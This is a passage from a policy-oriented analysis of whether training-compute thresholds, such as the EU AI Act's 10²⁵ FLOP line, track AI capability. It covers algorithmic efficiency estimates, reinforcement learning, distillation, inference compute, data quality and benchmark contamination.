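The 57-fold figure depends heavily on one outlier. The slopes in Scher's full results range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and the highest comes from a single score level at which six models set successive records within seven months. Without that level, the weighted mean falls to about 25-fold, while the median hardly changes. Scher followed three of the levels for more than two years and found rates of 9-fold, 11-fold and 16-fold a year. The faster rates came from shorter periods, so they are weak evidence of how quickly efficiency improves over several years.

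A commenter suspected that the results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which were trained so inefficiently that almost any successor would look efficient. Scher removed both and still got a median gain of 16-fold and a weighted mean of 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Two other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks, and later models are more likely to have had reasoning training, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. In an example Scher gives, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat its Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, but it costs more to run because it writes far more tokens per answer.

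*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of running open-weight models at a fixed GPQA score fell 3.2-fold a year (interval 1.5 to 6.8). The paper treats the match with the 3-fold training estimate as agreement between two measurements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) adds a guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. These similar figures are weaker confirmation than they appear, because developers can lower the cost of running a model by spending more on training it, or the reverse. For example, they can train a small model for unusually long, which is expensive but makes a model that is cheap to run.

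The 3-fold estimate still has the most influence on policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, which matches the original interval from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Their data ended in 2023 and excluded post-training.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Much of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Progress at the frontier is the gain in capability that better methods bring to the largest new training runs.

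Matching an existing result is usually easier than achieving it first. Other developers know that the result is possible and may know how the first developer achieved it. They can also use the first model to produce training data for a smaller one, or distil it directly. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself.

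Distillation therefore counts as a huge efficiency gain in a catch-up estimate, but it doesn't advance the frontier in the same way. Anson Ho points out that if the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distilling the resulting model lets developers reproduce its capabilities with less compute but doesn't show them how to get more from another 10²⁵ FLOP. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because compute spent outside the final training run, for example on distillation or on producing synthetic data, can distort the relation between that run's compute and the model's capability. Scher included them because developers will in practice use existing models to train new ones. Scher's approach is better for judging how soon a dangerous capability could spread, while Ho and colleagues' is better for judging what the next frontier model might do.

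Mertens and colleagues found the same split among 809 models. Shared progress raised compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5, while the least compute any major developer used to reach a low score fell 50-fold.

The usual estimates of algorithmic progress also include gains from better data. Anson Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone could improve 10-fold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are fairly similar. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with many combinations of the publicly known methods and public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. The newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

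Multiplying the two improvements would give a 44-fold gain. But when Patel and Han changed data and methods together, they measured a gain of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, so the two improvements must partly overlap. This yearly rate is the lowest of all the estimates, and it may not apply to large models. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have less room for useless material, and that many improvements in method help only in larger runs.

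### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most components saved less than half the compute. Together, the components cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate gains. Even with generous allowances for better data and other improvements they had not tested, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

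Most of the missing gain appeared when they compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced. At a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. The advantage grew because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. If the two designs follow the power laws L = A₁ × C₁^(−α₁) for the LSTM and L = A₂ × C₂^(−α₂) for the Transformer, then at equal loss

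C₁ / C₂ = constant × C₂^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

When α₂ is larger than α₁, the saving increases with every increase in compute, even if nobody invents anything else.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for a notable training run in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers increased efficiency 352-fold. The Chinchilla law, which corrected an earlier rule that had led developers to train on too little data, increased it a further 3.7-fold. Other improvements multiplied efficiency by another 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes, whose effects depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period may have been as low as 20-fold.

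The yearly rate of efficiency gain depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which they take to be twice as efficient as dense ones at any size. Efficiency in this series grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't grow relative to a dense Transformer, because that advantage is always a factor of two. The 63% comes entirely from larger training runs, which grew about 4.1-fold a year. If the saving over the LSTM is roughly proportional to C^0.35, where C is training compute, it grows by a factor of 4.1^0.35, or about 1.63, each year.

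If most gains work this way, efficiency gains would slow sharply once developers stopped scaling up their training runs, and developers with small budgets would benefit less than those at the frontier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. It also says that Gundlach and colleagues have shown "conclusively" that the rate of efficiency gains depends on scale.

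That is too strong, because their models had at most 29 million parameters. Anson Ho notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the main result is an extrapolation across about five powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. They also did not test data or post-training, and there are signs of large gains without larger training runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on the MMLU knowledge test. Epoch AI's essay uses this comparison to estimate a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Ho also says that frontier models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute.

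### What happens to a fixed figure

The next table shows how much compute a developer would need to reproduce a capability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, if efficiency rose at a constant rate.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² | 15 months |
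| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months |

After two years, the compute estimates from the highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of 400. The bottom row is best read as an extreme, since the score levels Scher followed for more than two years imply between 4 × 10²² and 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Still, even if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, after two years a developer could build a model as capable as those that once crossed the EU's line while staying well below it.

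The catch-up rates cannot predict what a 10²⁵ FLOP training run will achieve in future. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, a run of that size would after two years match a run of 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP using the old methods, nearly 80 times the estimated training compute of Grok-3. Nobody has trained such a model, so developers would have nothing to catch up with or distil.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested more directly whether a given amount of compute continues to indicate the same level of capability. Using thousands of open-weight models, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models do not exceed at each level of pre-training compute. They then tested whether this limit held for models from the next period. It held to within two percentage points on four of six benchmarks, including GPQA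 and MMLU-Pro, but kept rising on difficult mathematics.

This result is only weak support for fixed thresholds, because the test was not very sensitive. The later periods were only three months long, and efficiency that triples every year rises by about a third in that time. An error of two percentage points is also large when only 2% of models are meant to exceed the limit, because it means twice as many can. The contrast between subjects is more informative. Zhang and colleagues found that post-training adds little on knowledge tests but a great deal in mathematics, so a compute figure probably goes out of date faster for skills that depend on reasoning.

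Defenders of compute as an indicator can reply that efficiency gains also improve the most capable models. If the gains multiply everyone's effective compute by the same factor, as Fogelson and colleagues assume, the ranking of models does not change, and the largest run should still produce the most capable one. Gains that grow with scale would widen the lead of the largest runs.

Suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁵ FLOP today, frontier compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses similar figures and rounds the growth of effective compute to 10-fold a year. After two years, a new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it is more capable than today's best model. But the largest run then uses 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has an effective compute of 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 16 times that of the model trained with 10²⁵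 FLOP.

The ranking holds only for models released close together. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, a developer with a third of a rival's compute can make up the difference in less than six months. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 were within a factor of three of its compute, so among them a few months' difference in release date could matter as much as the difference in compute. Some developers also have better methods than others, as the large unexplained differences among the 809 models showed.

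Whether a legal threshold should fall or rise therefore depends on its purpose. If it is meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous capability, it has to fall as efficiency improves. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, reaches this conclusion and warns that such models may eventually need so little compute that developers could train them on small, unmonitored clusters. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise with the size of the largest training runs. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones, which suggests raising the threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, add that regulators might also raise a threshold if models above it turn out to pose little risk, or if cheaper computing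 brings too many small developers under it.

A threshold set in effective compute would account for better methods. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than training compute, but much harder to measure. Regulators would have to settle on an efficiency gain for each new model, and researchers' estimates of the average gain still differ by more than a factor of ten.

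## What does a training-compute figure leave out?

Training compute would be an incomplete measure even if it were perfectly corrected for algorithmic efficiency. The total doesn't show how a developer divided compute between the stages of training, and it omits much of the compute behind other models that helped with the training. It also excludes the compute used to run the model after its release. These gaps mattered less when the EU drafted the AI Act. A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, puts pre-training at 90% to 99% of total training compute at that time. Developers have since moved a good deal of compute from pre-training to other uses.

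### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own attempts at a problem instead of predicting existing text. A program or a second model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer. Developers use it to train reasoning models to work through a problem in many steps before answering.

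A small amount of reasoning training can have a large effect. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's o1, at its high reasoning setting, with GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI probably built it on. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA and 50% on MATH Level 5, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o.

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI would have gained almost nothing by using the same compute for more pre-training. A rough calculation supports this. If GPQA scores rise with compute as steeply as MMLU-Pro scores did in the regression by Mertens and colleagues, 10% more pre-training compute would have added about half a percentage point to GPT-4o's score. Raising it from 48% to 77% through pre-training alone would have taken more than a hundred times as much compute.

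Some of o1's gain comes from inference compute (the computation used to run a trained model) rather than reinforcement learning, because o1 writes out long chains of reasoning when it answers a question. The compute figures are Epoch AI's best guesses.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning on top of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that those steps used one-fifth as much compute as pre-training. If pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total rose only to about 4.0 × 10²⁴, so a training-compute figure would barely distinguish the model before reinforcement learning from the model after it. The gain would probably be smaller in other subjects, since Zhang and colleagues found that post-training adds little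 on knowledge tests.

### Why GPT-5 could use less compute than GPT-4.5

Reinforcement learning improved capability a lot for little additional computation, partly because developers had been using so little compute for it. If capability rises roughly with the logarithm of the compute in each stage, each tenfold increase in a stage's compute brings a similar gain, and a tenfold increase takes less extra compute when the stage is small.

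| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pre-training compute | After a tenfold increase | Rise in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 100% | 82% |
| 100% | 1,000% | 450% |

Epoch AI explains GPT-5 similarly, arguing that OpenAI could gain more by scaling up the post-training of a smaller model than by doing another very large pre-training run. As an invented example, suppose pre-training used 10 units of compute for GPT-4.5 and 4 for GPT-5. OpenAI could then use another 4 units on reinforcement learning for GPT-5, and the total of 8 would still be below GPT-4.5's. OpenAI could have applied the same reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5, but it would have been slower and more expensive, because the compute needed for each attempt at a problem grows in proportion to the model's active parameters.

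Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 probably wouldn't repeat the drop. As the table shows, this is because the first tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute add relatively little to the total, but once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, the next one multiplies the total by more than five. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, against 4- to 5-fold a year for pre-training. At that rate, a developer that started with reinforcement learning at 10% of pre-training compute would reach parity within five months and ten times pre-training compute within another five. Developers can't add chips that fast for long, so the growth had to slow.

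Outsiders don't know what share of training compute goes to reinforcement learning in the leading closed models of 2026. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. For most closed models even the total is an estimate, so any published split would be a guess based on that estimate.

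Epoch AI warns that the sum of pre-training and post-training compute could become a steadily worse proxy for capability if post-training keeps its high returns at larger scales. But the proxy might instead improve, because a developer that gets more from reinforcement learning than from pre-training will keep moving compute towards it until the advantage disappears. Once most have done so, two models with the same total should again be more comparable, and the o1 period will turn out to have been a transition. This argument is weaker if the returns differ by subject. One developer might then put most of its compute into programming and mathematics while another with the same total spreads it more widely, and a regulator interested in a particular dangerous capability could not tell the two models apart by their totals.

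### Distillation and synthetic data

A model can also gain abilities from compute used in a different training run. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Developers often train the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token that appeared in the text. They can also train the student on new material written by the teacher, called synthetic data.

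Both methods use compute to train the teacher, run it to produce outputs, and train the student. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write 2 trillion tokens of text, then trains a new dense model with 30 billion parameters on them. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations because it needs only a forward pass, while training on a token takes about 6N. The last column applies the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models.

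| Computation | FLOP | Does it count towards the student's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 3.6 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Running the teacher to write the text | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes, unless the text is publicly accessible |
| Training the teacher | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |

The student's official total is 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold, although its teacher was trained with nearly four times the threshold. Most of the student's total comes from running the teacher to generate training text. If somebody publishes that text before the developer uses it, the total falls to 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, even though the student is just as capable. The Commission has a reasonable practical reason for excluding public synthetic data, since developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text.

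A developer that buys outputs from a closed model can't calculate precisely how much compute went into generating them, because it doesn't know how many parameters the model has. Microsoft, for example, trained phi-4 on text generated by GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, and adds that phi-4 is an extreme case because it used so much synthetic data.

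Leading developers also distil their own models. Meta used the much larger Behemoth to help train the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models. The smaller models' compute totals would not include any of the compute used to train Behemoth. Developers distil mainly because the smaller models are cheaper to run, so these are probably the models that most people use.

Synthetic data now includes more than text, which makes it harder to account for. Moonshot AI used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, including descriptions of tools, tasks to complete with them and criteria for marking the results. Developers also use models to rate and filter training data, or to add missing steps to solved mathematics problems. Those steps may take only a few hundred tokens per problem, but they teach the model being trained the method as well as the answer.

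Training compute can still indicate that a capability exists, because every student model needs a capable teacher. If a large training run produced the teacher, regulators who track large runs already know that the capability exists, but they will not know who else has acquired it.

### Inference compute

A model's training compute stays the same after release, but its users can choose how much computation it uses on each task. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using more. A model can reason sequentially, writing a longer chain of steps or revising its work before it answers. It can also make several attempts in parallel, and a program then picks the best or most common answer. Some methods combine the two by extending several lines of reasoning and dropping the weaker ones.

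Parallel attempts are the easier to analyse. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

In the last two rows, a model with a tenth of the success rate catches up by making ten times as many attempts. This is the simplest form of the trade between training and inference compute, in which a user can run a worse model more often instead of relying on a developer to train a better one.

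The trade works this well only if there is a way to recognise a success. A program can test whether code runs or check a formal proof, but it can't easily judge a business plan. Without a check, the user can take the most common answer. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time is right about 85% of the time by majority vote over 25 independent attempts. If it is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to about 15%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so the gains are smaller than this calculation suggests. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that for many early uses of language models, voting and revision improved accuracy too little to justify the cost.

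One theory treats reasoning as a random search through the skills that a language model has learned. It implies that accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of inference compute, as earlier experiments had found. It also implies that the best way to use a given amount of compute depends on the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model. Because the theory is simplified, it explains the shape of the curve better than it predicts any particular model's score.

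Game-playing programs gave early evidence that a trained model can perform better when it uses more computation at run time. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used one trained network to suggest moves in the game of Go and to judge positions. The network played competently without search, but Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe its play as far stronger with a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero also gained more from extra thinking time than conventional game engines did.

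A language model uses far less compute on a single task than in training, even if it makes many attempts. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate a token, ignoring the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text. A thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take 8.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a five-millionth of the compute Meta used to train the model. Summed over all tasks, however, inference compute exceeds training compute once the model has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on, because training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as generation. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues say that inference often uses substantially more compute than training for frontier models.

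The best balance between compute spent on training a model and compute spent on running it depends on how often somebody will use the model. A company that answers billions of questions a day has good reason to spend more on training if that makes each answer cheaper. Someone who needs to succeed only once, such as an attacker looking for a single flaw in a program, can use a weaker model and pay for thousands of attempts.

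Tools widen the range further. Epoch AI shows that OpenAI's o3 scored significantly higher with tools than without them, with no extra training. It also gives the example of Claude Code, which connects Anthropic's Claude models to external tools and databases and makes them much more capable programmers. One trained model therefore has a range of capabilities, depending on how long it reasons, how many attempts it makes and what software surrounds it, but its training-compute figure is the same across that range. The upper end can rise after release as other people build better tools. Anyone who tests a model's autonomy has to choose a point within the range by setting a budget.

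### What counts under the EU's rules

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training, which Recital 111 says includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. In its guidelines, the Commission extends this to all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues similarly recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters, unless a specific exception applies. The main alternative, in the Biden administration's since-revoked executive order on AI, counted pre-training and post-training but not synthetic data generation, so the same model could have had different totals under the order and the AI Act.

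Reinforcement learning counts under the guidelines because it updates the parameters. The compute used to generate synthetic data counts too, even if the data are discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must include the compute for all 100, unless the data are public. A developer that merges several models must add up the compute used to train each of them.

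Besides public synthetic data and the training of a teacher model, the exceptions cover:

- evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model
- research that helps only through what the staff learn from it, including failed experiments
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts during reinforcement learning
- repeated calculations that a developer performs to save memory.

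The exception for reward models may become more significant. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Two developers could report the same total even if one had used far more compute on its reward model. The exception for research is easier to defend, because one experiment may improve dozens of later models and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them. But it also means the official figure can be far below the compute a developer used to achieve a result.

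### Modified models

Erben and colleagues point out that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified version of an old one. For updates by the original developer, the Commission avoids this problem by counting everything the developer does after the start of the large pre-training run as work on the same model. Further training adds to the compute total even after release, so a model that starts below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold can cross it later. The developer must keep monitoring the total and notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

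A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

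Judging by reasoning models, the one-third criterion is too high to identify every large gain in capability. If an unrelated company had done the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1-Zero, it would have used only a fifth of the original compute and stayed under the criterion. OpenAI's reasoning training for o1 was probably well below it too. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, but expects it to matter more as companies use more compute to modify models. It also says its approach may change.

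### When the two estimates disagree

Developers can estimate their training compute from hardware use or from the parameter formula, if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. The two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is more than that margin.

One of the Commission's examples suggests that the gap can be much larger. A language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 hours of H100 time, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming that the chips ran at half their peak speed. If the model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the largest amount in the Commission's other examples, the parameter formula gives only 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. It would take 108 trillion tokens to match the Commission's figure. The chips may have run well below half their peak speed, or they may have done work that the formula doesn't include, such as running a teacher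 model.

Each method has its own typical errors. The hardware method depends heavily on the share of peak speed that the developer assumes. It also counts the repeated calculations that the guidelines exclude. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer that uses a chip's 16-bit speed for a run in 8-bit arithmetic could be wrong by a factor of two. The parameter formula works well for pre-training but misses much of the compute used in reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer generates four attempts for every one it trains on, all of equal length. For each token it trains on, generation takes 8N operations and training takes 6N, a total of 14N, but the formula includes only the 6N. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training, developers will have to track generation separately or rely on hardware records.

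The European Commission doesn't seem to have revised these rules in 2026. In late August its website still had the July 2025 guidelines. They are not legally binding, but the Commission uses them as its interpretation of the law and will follow them in enforcement, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Its power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026.

Enforcement still depends largely on figures that developers calculate themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 The Future Society and other civil-society groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims, including those about compute. An inspector would need chip records as well as parameter and token counts, and would have to learn which other models had generated data for the training run.

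## What do the size, quality and content of the training data reveal?

Training compute already accounts for the size of the training data set, because C = 6ND. For a model whose training compute is known, the token count shows only how the developer divided that compute between a larger model and more text. The formula does not include the quality or subject matter of the data, and both can change what a model can do without changing its compute.

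### Tokens per parameter

Before 2022, developers used most of their extra compute to make models larger. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that a developer who doubles the size of a model should also double the data. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

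Chinchilla had 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 per parameter, and this became the standard ratio. Their scaling law explains why one ratio can suit every budget:

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

L is the loss, E is the unavoidable part, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can increase D only by reducing N. The loss is lowest at the point where a small shift from one to the other raises one term exactly as much as it lowers the other. The experiments found α and β to be roughly equal, and in that case the best ratio is

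D/N = (B/A)^(1/α)

Compute does not appear on the right-hand side, so the ratio stays the same as budgets grow. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), a ratio of 20 corresponds to α ≈ 0.35 and B ≈ 2.85A. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found nearly the same ratio with a different text dataset.

With these constants, the reducible loss at r tokens per parameter is cosh(0.175 × ln(r/20)) times its value at the best split, where cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. The last column of the table converts this increase into extra compute.

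| Model | Tokens per parameter | Compute used, relative to a 20-to-1 model with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | about 1 | 2 times |
| Chinchilla | 20 | the same |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39 | 1.04 times |
| Llama 3 8B | about 1,900 | 5 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | about 21,000 | 33 times |

The last two rows are rough because they stretch the formula well beyond the ratios it was meant for. They still show that developers of small models now deliberately depart far from the Chinchilla ratio. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. By the same formula, a 20-to-1 model as good as Llama 3 8B would have needed about a fifth of the training compute, but it would have about 34 billion parameters and do more than four times as much arithmetic for every token it generated. Once users had generated about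 11 trillion tokens, the compute saved by running the smaller model would equal the extra compute Meta used to train it.

Training compute therefore overstates the capability of a small model trained on a very large amount of text. The token count alone is a worse guide. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on more than twice as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B, although the Llama model is more than 200 times larger and far more capable. The count also includes repeated passages, which improve the model less with each repetition. The EU lists data set size as a criterion alongside compute, and its main use to a regulator is in estimating the number of parameters, and so how cheaply other people could run the model.

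### Measuring quality

Data quality has no agreed unit, so researchers measure it by training identical models in the same way on different data sets and comparing their scores. *DataComp-LM* (2024) set up a testbed for such experiments and found that the most effective way to improve the data was to have a model decide which documents to keep. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens from the resulting data set, scored 64% on the MMLU knowledge test. Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

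Meta's Llama 3 8B also differs in design and training method, so the comparison with it does not show the effect of data alone. Patel and Han's experiments come closer to isolating that effect. In them, newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, tried to put quality into the scaling law itself:

L = A/Nᵅ + B/(Dᵝ × Qᵞ) + E

Q ranges from 0 to 1. A clean data set has Q = 1, which gives the original law, and a data set with 10% of its tokens corrupted has Q = 0.9. The idea behind the formula is that poor data act like a smaller amount of good data. For example, if someone randomly flips a share η of the labels in a classification task, D examples are worth about D × (1 − 2η)² clean ones. If η is 10%, a million examples are worth about 640,000 clean ones.

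Subramanyam and colleagues approximate that last expression by D × Q², which gives 810,000 and so understates the damage. Near Q = 1, the exact expression falls about as fast as Q⁴. They also tested the law on small language models, using three amounts of data and seven levels of added noise. The loss rose predictably as quality fell, and moderate noise did less harm than a proportional cut in data would have.

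The law works when the experimenter has added the noise and knows how much there is. Nobody can determine Q by inspecting a collection of web pages, textbooks and computer code. A corruption rate also doesn't capture the difference between a physics textbook and a celebrity gossip site. Which is better training material depends on what the model is for, and a researcher who measures quality with exam questions will tend to favour text that resembles exam questions.

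### Did Microsoft's Phi models learn the subject or the test?

Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on synthetic text written in the style of textbooks and exercises, and they score very well for their size. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, was trained on 9.8 trillion tokens and performs about as well as models with 70 billion parameters. By the 6ND formula, its training took 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2% of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Microsoft's efficiency factor, about 60, was also the highest of any developer in the regression by Mertens and colleagues.

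Textbook-style data may be an efficient way to teach a model. But Microsoft's training data might also have contained some of the test questions, a problem called contamination, or so many similar questions that the scores exaggerate what the models can do on other tasks.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for this by hiring people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular test of school arithmetic, and keeping the problems private. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Under time pressure, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones, so the new test was no harder.

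The Phi models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, as did most of the Mistral models. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. The most capable models of the time showed little or no drop.

Phi-2's scores were therefore inflated, but most of its advantage was real. A fall from 56% to 50% is equivalent to a roughly twofold difference in compute, using the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated for MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is a different test, so the conversion is only illustrative, but inflation of this size would explain very little of a 60-fold advantage.

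Microsoft says in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) that it improved its checks for contamination before training phi-4. It then tested the model on the American AMC mathematics competitions of November 2024, which took place after all the training data had been collected, so phi-4 can't have memorised the answers. It outscored much larger models. This is good evidence of real mathematical skill but weaker evidence of general ability, because competition problems are short, self-contained exercises of the kind that textbooks teach. A model could be excellent at them and mediocre at finding a fault in a large unfamiliar program.

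### How badly can contamination distort scores?

Contamination can greatly raise a score when the training data contains enough copies of the test. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test and its solutions. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them almost to the maximum. Scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, because the models had learned no mathematics.

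A scaling law fitted to the loss on the test predicts how low the loss would go with unlimited compute and no contamination. Even one copy of the test in the training data usually took the loss below that level.

These results do not carry over directly to frontier models. The largest model had 344 million parameters and was trained on about 7 billion tokens, so 100 copies of the test made up about 2% of its training data. A leaked test would be a tiny share of a 15-trillion-token data set, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that more fresh data weakens the effect. However, the larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies.

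Contamination is easier in later training, where data sets are much smaller. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.5% on six tests after further training on 15,000 clean examples. When researchers replaced part of that data with three copies of the tests, keeping the set about the same size, the average rose to 53.3%. With 1.2 million clean examples, it was 61.2%. Contamination therefore produced more than half the gain that came from using 80 times as much clean data.

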